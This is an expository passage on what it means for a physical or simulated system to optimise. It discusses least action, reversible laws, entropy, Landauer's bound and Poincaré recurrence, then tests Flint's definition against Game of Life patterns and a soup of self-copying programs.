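The first term in the bracket comes from the kinetic energy and the second from the potential energy. If τ is less than half the natural period, the bracket is positive, so staying still has less action than the imagined swing. For longer τ, the bracket is negative and the swing has less action. For a path with two swings, one to each side, we replace π/τ with 2π/τ. The table is for a mass of one kilogram, a period of two seconds and swings of 10 centimetres.

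| Time between the fixed ends | Action of one slow swing | Action of two faster swings | Action of staying still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0 |
| 1 second | 0 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 1.5 seconds | −0.021 | 0.029 | 0 |

After 1.5 seconds, staying still has neither the least nor the greatest action. It is a *saddle point*, like the mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) proves this for every motion of the spring, including rest, and *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) gives an elementary proof that the action stops being the least at exactly half a period.

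Gray and Taylor also show that the action is never a true maximum, because adding tiny, very fast wiggles to a path raises the kinetic energy a great deal while hardly changing the potential energy, and so increases the action. For a short enough stretch of any actual path, though, the action is a minimum. They compare this with a rubber band stretched along a great circle on a slippery sphere. A band that covers less than half the circle snaps back when pulled aside, but one that covers more than half can slide off round the other side of the sphere, even though each short piece of it lay along the shortest route.

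### Purpose in nature

Early writers on these principles thought they had found something close to intention in nature. According to *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015), Fermat, Leibniz, Maupertuis and Euler were all sure that nature is thrifty because God is perfect. Maupertuis announced a version of the principle in 1744, in which the action was always a minimum, and he took this economy as a sign of God's existence. But *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes his admission that he shared, up to a point, many mathematicians' distaste for final causes in physics, which explain things by the ends they serve. Leibniz held that every fact can be explained both by a final cause and by an efficient cause, meaning what brought it about.

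To apply the principle of least action, we have to specify where the particle will end up, so it can look as if the destination helps determine the route. This is a better argument for purpose than the idea that nature minimises action, because it doesn't depend on the action always being least.

Hamilton answered the argument from thrift in 1833. He objected that nature often spends lavishly the very quantity it supposedly saves, and he preferred to speak of *stationary* action. Butterfield answers the argument from destinations by pointing out that the principle is equivalent to ordinary equations of motion. The spring shows how. Alter its path x(t) to x(t) + εη(t), where η can be any smooth function that is zero at both ends. Writing one dot for velocity and two for acceleration, the part of the change in S that is proportional to ε is

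ε ∫ (mẋη̇ − kxη) dt = −ε ∫ (mẍ + kx)η dt,

where k is the stiffness of the spring. This is zero for every choice of η only if mẍ = −kx at every moment. The final position has dropped out, and the acceleration depends only on where the mass is now. The starting position and velocity then determine the whole path, including its end. Butterfield concludes that an explanation by efficient causes is at least as good as one by final causes.

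This doesn't prove that final causes are absent, because the equivalence of two formulations doesn't show which one explains the other. We learn more by knocking the puck sideways halfway across the ice. It then arrives somewhere other than its original destination, and its path after the knock has stationary action for the new endpoint. A person walking to the original destination would correct their course after being knocked aside.

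The spring isn't an exception, even though a mass with a period of two seconds that sets off from the middle at any speed is back there exactly one second later. If we give it an extra push after half a second, it won't be in the middle at that moment, and even without the push it doesn't stop there. Gerd Sommerhoff, whose ideas *A Sharper Image* (2020) discusses, thought that goal-directedness is an objective property that we can discover by watching a system over time, without assuming that it has a mind. One of his conditions is that at some moment the action has to fit the environment in a particular way if the goal is to follow. The chess guardian's choice of side has to fit the side the hand comes from. The puck's motion doesn't have to fit the endpoint in this way, because we only choose the endpoint when we set the problem.

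### Every lawful history passes

Every history that the laws permit satisfies the principle, including those of the puck and of the satellite and billiard balls that Flint's definition excludes. This is a problem for anyone who accepts that the principle involves no purpose but still calls it optimisation. Friction complicates this a little, because K − U for a rolling ball alone doesn't account for the energy the ball loses, but in classical mechanics the principle can still cover the ball together with all the molecules it warms.

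Suppose the reference distribution covers all imaginable paths between two endpoints, and paths with stationary action rank highest. Stationary paths are a vanishingly small share of these, so every particle scores an unbounded number of bits. If the distribution covers only lawful paths, every particle scores zero. A builder and a brick get the same score in both cases. The commenter's ordering, in which "the laws of physics continue unbroken" ranks highest, has the same problem, although physicists had good reasons to study the ordering by action.

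Whether the action is a minimum or a saddle point varies from system to system, but not in a way that helps us identify optimisers. For the resting mass on a spring, the action is a minimum for the first second and a saddle point after that, although nothing about the mass has changed. By contrast, Gray and Taylor show that if the potential energy is shaped like a rounded crest, U = −Cx² with C positive, the action is a minimum however long the motion lasts. Saddle points arise because a valley brings neighbouring paths back together, whereas a crest drives them apart. If least action were the mark of an optimiser, a ball balanced on the crest would qualify for longer than a ball at the bottom of the valley.

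The valley and the crest differ in the shape of U, which both the principle and the ordinary equations of motion take as an input. To find out whether a system tends towards a target, we still have to see where its lawful paths go from different starting points.

### A whole history as one object

The action scores a complete path rather than a state at one moment. On the *block-universe* view of time, past, present and future all exist equally, and the world is a single four-dimensional whole in which nothing flows or comes into being. Complete histories are the basic objects on this view, so someone who holds it might think that a definition in terms of systems *moving* towards targets can't be fundamental.

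But such a definition doesn't require anything to flow. We can go back to the groove with seven notches and write down four-moment histories of the ball in a valley, on a level table and on a crest.

| First notch | Valley | Level table | Crest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
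| −2 | −2, −1, 0, 0 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2, −3, −3, −3 |

The table is static, but it contains an exact counterpart to "the ball in the valley tends towards notch 0": the valley's histories begin at many different notches and all end at 0. (The three starting notches left out of the table behave the same way.) The histories on the level table end at as many different notches as they begin at. On the crest, every history except one ends at 3 or −3, so the groove there has a different target set.

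The same account covers perturbations. If someone moves the ball in the valley from notch 2 to notch −2, the full history breaks the valley's law at the push. But the part after the push is −2, −1, 0, 0, which is already in the table, much as the reviewer of Flint's post would expect.

The restatement only works if we keep two things, the first of which is an order among the moments. The valley's histories come together at 0 when read from left to right and spread out from 0 when read from right to left, so without an order we couldn't tell gathering from scattering. The block-universe view keeps this order, since it denies that the present moves along the series but still holds that some moments are earlier than others. As with the heap, the order needn't be one of time, as long as something independent of the ranking fixes it.

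The other is a family of histories. The history 0, 0, 0, 0 occurs under all three laws, so nobody could tell from that block alone whether it belonged to an optimising system. The choice of family matters, and Butterfield distinguishes three ways in which mechanics uses possibilities. We can vary the starting conditions and keep the laws. We can keep the laws of motion but vary the problem, for example by changing the forces. Or we can imagine histories that break the laws. A basin of attraction requires only different starting conditions, while replacing x² − 14x by x² − 6x in a solver changes the problem. The principle of least action compares the actual path mostly with paths that no particle could follow under the given forces. That is why every lawful history passes its test, and why the test cannot show whether lawful histories converge.

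A single block may contain some of the comparisons we need. If a thousand balls in it roll into similar valleys from different heights, we can treat each descent as a short history of its own. But we can't do this for a world whose entire history is one ball resting at notch 0. Whether that ball is in a valley depends on what laws are. On a *Humean* view, laws are only the best summary of everything that happens, and the best summary of 0, 0, 0, 0 is presumably that nothing ever moves. That is also the law of the level table, so the ball wouldn't belong to an optimising system. If dispositions are instead real even when they never show, as with the untouched tripwire, the ball could be in a valley even though nothing ever pushes it.

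## A gas, a tree and laws that lose no information

The ball in the valley satisfies Flint's definition because histories that begin at seven different notches all end at the same notch. This needs a law that loses information. Notches −1, 0 and 1 all lead to 0, so the state of a ball at 0 doesn't reveal where it was a step earlier. The known fundamental laws for closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings, lose no information because they are *reversible*, meaning that every state has exactly one predecessor. This is the hardest objection from physics to defining optimisation by convergence, because it suggests that no closed system ever converges.

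### Why many states can't end up in fewer

In a world with finitely many states and a reversible law, any 100 different states lead to 100 different states after one step, because no state can have two predecessors. The same holds at every later step, so the 100 can never all be inside a target set with fewer than 100 members at the same time.

In Flint's examples, the target lies inside the basin. Suppose a closed system follows a reversible law, and every state in the basin has reached the target by some later time. The target must then have at least as many states as the basin, so the two are the same set. Counted in exact states, such a system is therefore no better than the capped bottle.

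A reversible law also leaves the average absolute optimisation of all states unchanged if the reference distribution makes them equally likely, because the law only shuffles them. For example, a law for three coins might swap "no heads" with "three heads" and leave other outcomes unchanged. Starting with no heads then gains 3 bits, and starting with three heads loses 3.

Counting doesn't work for real particles, because their positions and velocities vary continuously. Halving every number between 0 and 1 gives each result exactly one predecessor, yet it squeezes the numbers into an interval half as long. For continuous systems, we need to know that the law preserves *volume* in the state space, which physicists call phase space. Its coordinates are the positions q and momenta p of all the particles, where momentum is mass times velocity.

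Liouville's theorem says that if we follow every state in some region of phase space, the region may change shape but its volume stays the same. *Ergodicity and the Approach to Equilibrium*, a set of physics lecture notes, derives this from Hamilton's equations, which give the motion in terms of the energy H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A region grows or shrinks according to how fast neighbouring states move apart, added up over all the directions in phase space. For one position and one momentum, this sum is

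∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) + ∂/∂p (−∂H/∂q) = 0,

because the order of the two differentiations makes no difference. Any spreading in position comes with an equal squeezing in momentum.

Suppose some one-kilogram pucks are sliding on smooth ice, with positions from 0 to 1 metre and speeds from 1 to 2 metres per second. Their states fill a square of area 1. A second later, the slowest pucks have moved 1 metre and the fastest 2, so the square has become a parallelogram, but its area is still 1. With friction, the area would shrink. For a damped spring, with ẍ + 2βẋ + Ω²x = 0, the lecture notes show that the area falls exponentially, at a rate of 2β. But that equation leaves out the molecules that the friction warms, and Liouville's theorem applies again once we include them.

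The counting argument requires only that each state have a unique predecessor. A reversible law meets this requirement even if it looks different in a film run backwards. According to the lecture notes, the microscopic laws of nature don't quite look the same in reverse unless we also exchange matter with antimatter and left with right. The basic equation of quantum mechanics also keeps different states different, although physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement.

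### A tree and a mushroom in sealed boxes

One of Flint's examples in *The ground of optimization* is a tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, from seed to full-grown, and the target contains those where the tree is full-grown. If someone cuts the tree down at the base, it sprouts again. Flint points out that the target is tiny compared with all the ways to arrange the same atoms, most of which are a uniform haze of gas. But his definition compares the target with the *basin*, and the counting argument applies to that comparison.

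A commenter objected on these grounds that no closed physical system meets the definition. Entropy, which we can take for now as the logarithm of the number of exact states that fit a description, tends to increase. So there are vastly fewer ways to arrange soil, a seed and sunlight than soil, a tree and the heat it has given off. A real tree isn't a closed system, since light comes in and heat goes out, so the commenter replaced it with a mushroom, which can grow from spores in a sealed box of soil and air without any light. Again, far more exact states fit a description of the grown mushroom than of the soil and nutrients it grew from.

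This can be true even though a mushroom looks like a much more special arrangement than soil, because growing one also releases heat and gas, whose molecules can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. The commenter considered describing the states differently to capture our sense that the mushroom is special, but saw no rigorous way to do it.

Flint himself accepts that, because of entropy, any sealed chamber will eventually use up its power source and everything in it will decay into a uniform gas. In that sense, he says, there are no optimising systems. He doesn't find this very serious, because scientists often study steady states that can't last for ever. We say that a thermostat can keep a house warm without adding that both will one day be gas. He suggests that the definition could be refined by assuming an external power source, or by requiring the system to approach its target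 only up to some time T.

The time limit addresses the eventual decay but not the commenter's objection, since a reversible law can't reduce the number of exact states even in the first second. The power source is more promising but isn't enough on its own, because a lamp in a perfectly insulated box would eventually overheat the tree. A reply to the commenter adds that the entropy needs somewhere outside the system to go. It suggests that a system with X bits of optimisation has to get rid of at least X bits, but leaves open how to define the source and the sink exactly.

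### Clearing a register by swapping

A very small computer shows how this works. It has two registers, each of which can hold any of eight values, 0 to 7. The first holds an unknown value a, and the second is blank, which here means that it holds 0. The law swaps their contents:

(a, 0) → (0, a).

The first register now holds 0, whatever it held before. Its possible states have gone from eight to one, a reduction of 3 bits. But the pair of registers had eight possible states before the swap and still has eight. A second swap would restore the original contents, so no information has been lost.

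| Second register at the start | Possible values of the first register, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 8, then 1 | 3 bits |
| 0 or 1 | 8, then 2 | 2 bits |
| Any of the eight values | 8, then 8 | None |

After the swap, the second register contains the old value of the first. If someone now overwrites the first register with a new value, another swap will bring back the old value instead of 0, so we need a third register that is still blank. To recover from ten such disturbances, the computer needs 30 blank bits. Under a reversible law, the robustness in Flint's definition therefore uses up more blank space with each disturbance. The same applies to the ball in the valley, because each time it settles, the motion of the molecules in the ground carries the information about where it started.

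Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, lists three ways in which an agent can narrow the possible states of some part of the world without reducing the total entropy. Two of these are releasing heat into the surroundings and storing the information in the agent's own memory. The classic example of the second is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a small door in a partition so that all the molecules of a gas collect on the right. A molecule now on the right may have started on either side, and because the physical law is reversible, the demon's memory has to record which side it was. The demon can therefore continue only while it has free memory.

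The third way looks like an exception, because it uses no free memory. Suppose both registers already hold the same unknown value, and the law subtracts the second from the first, counting round from 0 to 7 where necessary:

(a, a) → (0, a).

Adding the second register to the first reverses this. The first register has again gone from eight possible values to one, although the second was never blank and hasn't changed. The resource here is the match between the registers. Creating that match usually requires a blank register, though, because an unknown value can only be copied into a register that is blank.

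### The price of three bits

A swap has no minimum cost in energy, but making the second register blank again does, if the information in it has to leave as heat. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that the surroundings must then gain at least as much entropy as the register loses. For eight equally likely values, this is k ln 8, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Multiplying by the temperature T gives the least heat that the surroundings must receive:

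kT ln 8 = 3kT ln 2 ≈ 8.6 × 10^−21 joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature.

A single photon of green light carries about 40 times this much energy, so Landauer's bound is far from limiting how fast a tree can grow.

Experiments support the bound for single bits. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues held a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap with two wells, one for 0 and the other for 1, and erased the bit by forcing the bead into one of them. As they did this more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2. The bound applies only to the average, because random jostling by the surrounding molecules makes the heat vary from one erasure to the next. Some philosophers of physics, notably John Norton, still dispute the general proofs of the bound.

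### The gas that goes back into its bottle

In a world with finitely many states and a reversible law, every trajectory eventually returns to its starting state. Because the number of states is finite, the trajectory must at some point repeat one. The first state it repeats must be the starting state, because any other would have two different predecessors, which a reversible law forbids. So every state lies on a cycle, and no trajectory can enter a target from outside and stay there forever.

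Henri Poincaré proved a similar result for continuous systems. A small region of phase space keeps the same volume as it evolves from one step to the next. The available space has finite volume, so at least two of the region's successive images must overlap. If we run both backwards until the earlier one is the original region, they still overlap, so some state that began in the region has returned to it. A more careful version of the argument shows that almost every state in the region returns.

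*Ergodicity and the Approach to Equilibrium* applies this to a bottle of perfume opened in a sealed, otherwise empty room. The perfume fills the room, but all its molecules will eventually return to the bottle, though this would take far longer than the present age of the universe. Even for just 100 molecules, only one arrangement in 2^100 puts them all in a given half of a box. If the molecules took up a new random arrangement a billion times a second, that arrangement would take about 40 trillion years to appear, on average.

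The lecture notes also describe a model by the mathematician Mark Kac that we can watch return to its starting state. Spins, each pointing up or down, sit at 2,500 places around a ring, and 201 of the links between neighbouring places contain a "flipper". At each step, every spin moves one place clockwise, and any that passes a flipper turns over. If all the spins start up, the ring soon looks evenly mixed. If we treat each flip as an independent chance event, we predict that the excess of up over down falls to about 3 per cent of its initial value within 20 steps. But after 2,500 steps, every spin has passed all 201 flippers and points down. After 5,000, they all point up again. Someone who watched only the first few hundred steps might think that an even mixture was the ring's permanent target.

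Many physical systems are, at least approximately, *ergodic*. In the long run, almost every trajectory in such a system spends time in each region in proportion to that region's share of the volume of states with the same energy. If a target fills a thousandth of that volume, the system will be in it a thousandth of the time, from almost any starting state. Dovetail concludes that optimisation is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems, because all trajectories eventually spread out around the state space. But we see apparent optimisation in systems whose laws are often ergodic, so the wiki suggests that optimisation can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

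Dovetail's "spread out" needs some care, because an ergodic system need not spread out a set of starting states. In one example from the lecture notes, states move at a steady speed across a square whose opposite edges join up, in a direction chosen so that no path closes. This system is ergodic, but a disc of starting states remains a disc for ever. A system with the stronger property of *mixing* stretches and folds such a disc until it is spread evenly over the whole square. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* says that if the state space necessarily gets mixed up like this, nobody can optimise the state. That is right about permanent optimisation, but a tree can live for centuries in a box that would take far longer to reach equilibrium.

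A reversible world needn't be ergodic. It may have several separate cycles, some better than others, and someone who could choose its initial state could put it on a good one forever. The good outcome would then be due entirely to that choice, because the law never moves a state from a bad cycle to a better one. It is also unclear whether our universe ever returns to an earlier state, since Poincaré's theorem requires a finite volume of phase space.

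### Does it depend on who is looking?

The registers appear to converge only because we described one and ignored the other. Someone who described only the second would see one possible value become eight. This is a simple case of *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by a few features and so treating many exact states as one. Since the same swap narrows one description and widens another, optimisation might seem to depend on the observer.

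Another commenter under Flint's post made the problem worse with the example of a metal bar. If we heat one end and leave the bar alone, its temperature evens out, and if we heat it again, the temperature evens out again. So if we describe the bar by its pattern of temperatures, it has a large basin and a small target, and it recovers from perturbations. The commenter suggested that the true optimiser might be the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system tends to increase. Every closed system would then trivially be an optimising system for higher entropy.

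Flint considers this possibility for the universe as a whole and rejects it. Almost all possible configurations are already at or near maximum entropy, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. But this depends on what we count. If the target for the 100 molecules in a box is any arrangement with 40 to 60 of them in the left half, it includes about 96 per cent of the exact arrangements, which gives only 0.05 bits. If we record just the *number* of molecules on the left, the target includes 21 of the 101 possible numbers, which gives about 2.3 bits. The commenter preferred the second count because we care about large-scale features rather than exact arrangements.

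If Flint excludes the universe by counting exact states, he must exclude the sealed tree too. If he judges both by large-scale features, the metal bar qualifies as an optimising system along with the tree. That isn't a serious problem, because his ball in a valley already qualifies, and it too comes to rest by warming its surroundings. Robustness doesn't distinguish the bar from more interesting cases. As the commenter noted, the bar still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece, while similar damage to a computer could disable an AI. Retargetability distinguishes them better, because no microscopic change would make the bar settle with one end hot.

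The second law also doesn't make every system an optimiser for any ordering we choose. Suppose we decide in advance to rank the sealed boxes by whether they contain a mushroom. Entropy rises both in a box of soil and spores and in a box of sterile sand, but only the first might move up this ordering.

There are two well-developed answers to whether entropy itself depends on the observer. *Quantum Coarse-Graining* (2016) holds that entropy is relative to an observer's knowledge. Thermodynamics seems objective because its usual observer knows only large-scale quantities such as temperature and volume. For example, the second register contains 3 bits of entropy for someone who doesn't know its value, and clearing it releases heat. Someone who knows that it holds 5 can clear it reversibly by subtracting 5.

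Daniel C argues that entropy should be objective, because a change in an onlooker's beliefs about the demon's memory can't affect how much work the demon can do. On this view, the relevant quantity is *algorithmic entropy*, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state. A memory of a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 looks full, but a very short program can produce it, so the demon could compress the contents and free almost all the space, which it couldn't do if the bits had no pattern. Ebtekar (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, uses a version of this quantity that requires no prior choice of large-scale variables or probabilities and that, under suitable conditions, seldom decreases.

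Algorithmic entropy still requires some choices. It depends on which computer runs the program, though Daniel C says this makes little difference for realistic computers. We must also divide phase space into small cells. And no general procedure can find the shortest program for every state, so the demon might have a capacity it could never discover how to use.

The two answers are closer than they look because, as Daniel C points out, learning what is in a memory physically changes the learner. Someone who has read the second register has a record of the 5 in their brain or notebook, and can use it to clear the register, just as one matching register was used to clear the other. So the entropy differs between the two observers because they differ physically, not just in opinion.

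This settles much of the dispute about entropy, but it gives no reason to describe the box by its mushroom rather than by the gas above it. We make that choice when we choose an ordering, and anyone can then check whether many different arrangements of soil lead to a mushroom.

A definition based on convergence must therefore specify which features of the system matter, how to count their possible values, and what state the surroundings start in. These requirements apply under any law. Reversibility limits what can happen in our universe, where one part can converge only if information about its past goes elsewhere. Under an irreversible law like the groove's, a whole world could converge without any blank space. What happens in our universe also depends on its initial state. If it had begun near maximum entropy, the same laws would have left it with almost no blank space, and almost certainly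 no trees.

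## Two artificial universes: the Game of Life and a soup of random programs

The groove with seven notches loses information, but it is too simple to contain anything like a tree or a guardian. Two richer worlds also have irreversible laws. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The other is a "soup" of short computer programs that run in random pairs and overwrite one another. People wrote the laws of both worlds, so we know them exactly and can restart either world from any state.

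### Sixteen patterns in the Game of Life

In Life, each cell of an unlimited square grid is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step, or generation, all cells update at once by the same rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three neighbours are on. According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, patterns in Life can simulate any Turing machine, and so run any computer program.

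A square of two by two cells on an otherwise empty board can hold 16 patterns, and one step settles the fate of each.

| Cells on | Patterns | Board after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Empty |
| 1 | 4 | Empty |
| 2 | 6 | Empty |
| 3 | 4 | All four cells on |
| 4 | 1 | All four cells on |

With three cells on, the fourth has exactly three neighbours that are on, so it switches on. The full square, called a *block*, then never changes. So 11 of the 16 patterns lead to the empty board and 5 to the block. A block could have come from any of those five, so the law is irreversible. Here the state of the whole world converges without any coarse-graining.

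Life also has nothing like conserved energy. Any conserved quantity would need to have the same value for the empty board as for every pattern that dies out, so it can't depend on how many cells are on. A *glider*, a pattern of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four generations without fuel. An *eater* is a pattern that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape, leaving nothing else on the board. The information about where the glider came from disappears, so the eater doesn't use up blank space as the swapped registers did, and Landauer's bound has no counterpart in the rule, though it still applies to any computer that runs Life.

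Arguments from thermodynamics therefore don't apply directly to Life, nor do results from Life apply directly to physics. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Altair lists several studies that use Life as a test world and argues for using reversible grids instead.

### An eater, a block and an empty board

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) match four of Flint's examples with patterns in Life and judge each by his definition.

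| Pattern in Life | Flint's counterpart | Does it count as optimising? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The capped bottle | No |
| Glider | The satellite | No |
| Eater | The ball rolling down a valley | Yes |
| An imagined eater that moves around looking for patterns to consume | The same ball with a robot to help it | Yes |

To make this exact, they treat the supposed agent as a finite pattern p and its surroundings as another pattern, the *context* c. They place p into c, overwriting whatever was in p's cells and in a one-cell border around them. The pattern is *robust* for a set of target states P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the board eventually enters P. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

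For the eater, P contains a single state, the eater alone on the board, and C contains boards with gliders heading towards it. One commenter points out that the gliders have to come along one particular diagonal. Another, Oscar Cunningham, mentions a larger pattern that can handle gliders on four adjacent diagonals, but says that most patterns in Life disintegrate if anything about them changes. The eater therefore counts as an optimising system only for a narrow range of disturbances.

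Krakovna and Kumar put every disturbance into the starting state. To disturb a pattern at generation 50, they choose a context with a glider that will hit it then, rather than changing a cell themselves. They accept that outside intervention could probably make some changes that no pattern in Life could. Their basic definition counts a board that enters P once and then leaves, so they also offer a stricter version in which the board has to stay in P.

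The "no" for the block is less clear than it seems, because a block missing any one of its four cells repairs itself in a single step, whereas water outside a capped bottle never goes back in. We can test the block more fully by hand if we place it in the middle of a six-by-six square, flip one cell in the square, and follow the rule until nothing changes.

| Result | Cells that lead to it, out of 36 | Where they are |
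|---|---|---|
| The block returns | 8 | The block's own 4 cells and the 4 corners of the square |
| The board ends up empty | 16 | The 8 that share an edge with the block, and the 8 next to the corners of the square |
| A stable pattern of five cells | 4 | The 4 that touch the block diagonally |
| A stable pattern of six cells | 8 | The middle 2 on each side of the square |

So the block recovers from 22 per cent of these flips. But a cell switched on further away has no live neighbours, so it dies at once without affecting the block. The block therefore recovers from 56 per cent of flips in an eight-by-eight square, and from 99.7 per cent in a 100-by-100 square. Its measured robustness depends almost entirely on the size of the square we choose.

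Krakovna and Kumar ran into the same difficulty with the empty board, which they first listed as an optimising system and compared with death and high entropy. A commenter doubted this, because Flint's target has to be small compared with the basin, and there are very many ways to be dead or to have high entropy. That is right about death in a loose sense, such as any board on which nothing moves. But they replied that their target was a single state, the board with no cells on at all. By Flint's ratio, and counting only the 16 patterns above, the empty board scores log2 11, or about 3.5 bits, and the block scores log2 5, or about 2.3. (They described the basin as the boards with no group of more than three cells on, which is slightly too generous, because three cells in an L become a block.)

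They dropped the example for a different reason. If the empty board qualifies because a stray cell dies on it, every finite pattern qualifies, because a stray cell far from it also dies. The commenter didn't mind this conclusion. Two planets heading for a collision 20 light years away will collide whatever people on Earth are doing, and we can treat the planets and the people as separate systems. The commenter's response seems better, because the distant cell would die with or without the block, so we learn nothing about the block from its death.

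They also leave open how to measure the size of P and C. Counting states doesn't work on an unlimited grid. The eater's basin is infinite because a glider can start at any distance from it, and the block's is infinite because a cell that will die can be anywhere. Other possible measures are the number of cells that are on and the length of the shortest description. This is the problem of the reference distribution again, and it arises here even though we know the law perfectly.

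For *retargetability*, they require a single set of contexts in which, for each goal on a list, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. One example is a glider gun, which keeps sending out gliders. If we rotate the gun, its gliders go to a different quarter of the board. Rotation changes many cells but takes only a few words to describe, so whether it is small depends on how we measure the change. Another is a pattern that acts as a Turing machine, which computes something else if we change the input on its tape. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict, because a stray glider could make the same change to the tape.

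### Flipping every cell near a glider gun

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes a more systematic test. He would put a glider gun on an empty board and rank states by how many gliders they contain. He would then flip each cell in turn, run the board for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. The best-known gun sends out a glider every 30 generations, so an undisturbed board would have about 33. He expects nearly every flip either to make no difference or to ruin the gun. A note in the draft says he would love to run the calculation, but he reports no result.

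Altair would use the same flips to find where an optimiser is. If changing certain cells ruins the result, he thinks it reasonable to say that the optimiser is "in" those cells. But he notes that changing some blank cells might create a new pattern that travels to the gun and destroys it, even though those cells aren't part of the gun. He hopes that flipping one cell at a time will avoid most such cases.

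It doesn't with the block, which recovers if we flip any one of its four cells. All 28 of the single flips that destroy it are of empty cells around it. So if we take the block's survival as the good result, single flips place the optimiser in the empty cells around the block, not in the block itself. Switching off two of the block's cells at once does destroy it, so Altair's plan to change sets of cells would do better, but we'd still need a reason to disregard the 28 flips outside the block.

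Cunningham says it is an open problem whether any pattern in Life can recover from a flip of any single cell. (He must mean a pattern with some cells on, since the empty board recovers trivially.) For the more limited task of surviving any single incoming glider, he suggests surrounding the pattern with a wall that would collapse predictably when hit, with machinery inside to rebuild it. The rebuilding would be so slow that two gliders a million generations apart could still defeat the design.

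### Could one corner control the whole board?

Flint asks a bolder question in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021). On a board of 10^30 by 10^30 cells, we choose the starting pattern for a square of 10^20 by 10^20 cells in one corner, which is one part in 10^20 of the area. The other cells start at random, and we have to choose without seeing them. Can we choose a pattern that makes the whole board look like a smiley face after 10^60 generations?

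We can't if the pattern has to work every time. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the rest of the board might happen to be empty except for a copy of our pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by half a turn. The rule applies equally to both copies, so the board will always look the same after half a turn, and a smiley face doesn't. Flint therefore asked instead for a pattern that works for at least 99 per cent of random starts.

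*Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how 15 suitably placed gliders can construct any pattern that colliding gliders can make, so building things is no longer the obstacle in empty space. But the rest of Flint's board isn't empty. A random region soon settles into what Life enthusiasts call *ash*, a scatter of small patterns that stay still or repeat.

Rivals are a minor problem. Cunningham estimates that a random area of A cells will probably contain a given pattern of n cells only if n is less than log2 A. For 10^60 cells, that limit is about 199 cells, or a 14 by 14 square, which is almost certainly too small for a pattern that does anything clever. Debris is the bigger problem. Cunningham tried to clear a path through it by slowly firing gliders along 20 adjacent diagonals, but the collisions made more debris than they removed, and it grew back towards the source.

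Enthusiasts have since developed better methods. Greene, commenting on experiments from October 2021, wrote that nobody had entirely proved the technology for clearing ash, but that a workable mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. A contributor to the forum thread *Life inside the game of life* adds that the mechanism doesn't have to be foolproof, because a pattern that clears ash and copies itself will still multiply on average if it fails less than half the time. One of Flint's commenters disagrees, strongly expecting that no starting pattern in Life could cope with random surroundings, but thinks that other grids with less fragile patterns could probably support one. Life's irreversibility helps the optimists' case a little, since a machine that clears ash doesn't have to put the information anywhere, but neither side has a proof.

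Flint also proposes that any successful pattern would work by being an AI that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses and acts on them. Several commenters disagree because ash is much the same everywhere. If one procedure clears some of it, people could build that procedure into the starting pattern, and nothing on the board would have to work it out. This is a strong objection to the question as Flint asks it, because the designer knows the rule and the statistics of the random region in advance. The objection would be weaker if one starting pattern had to succeed under several different rules.

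### Programs that overwrite one another

People design most of the impressive patterns in Life. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without a designer. All their programs started as random bytes, whereas Avida, which supplied the random programs in the study of functional information, normally starts from a self-copying program that somebody wrote.

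The soup contains 131,072 (2^17) programs of 64 bytes each. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte string, runs it for a limited time and cuts it in half again. Since programs and data share the same string, a program can rewrite itself and its partner. If a self-copying program S comes first in a pair, it overwrites its partner, and two copies of S go back into the soup. The computer doesn't score the programs or reward copying.

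Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detect a takeover by measuring how well the soup compresses. Their score is the entropy of the individual bytes, which depends only on how common each byte value is, minus the compressed size per byte. A random soup scores about zero because it doesn't compress. A soup full of zeros also scores zero, because it compresses only as well as its byte frequencies predict. A soup with many copies of one program made of varied bytes scores high. With a small rate of random mutation, 40 per cent of 1,000 runs had a takeover within about 16,000 epochs.

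They compared these runs with three others.

| Starting soup | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Default rate | About 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with a fixed schedule of pairings | None | About 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random | Default rate | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random, plus one self-copying program written by hand | Default rate | 128 | 22% |

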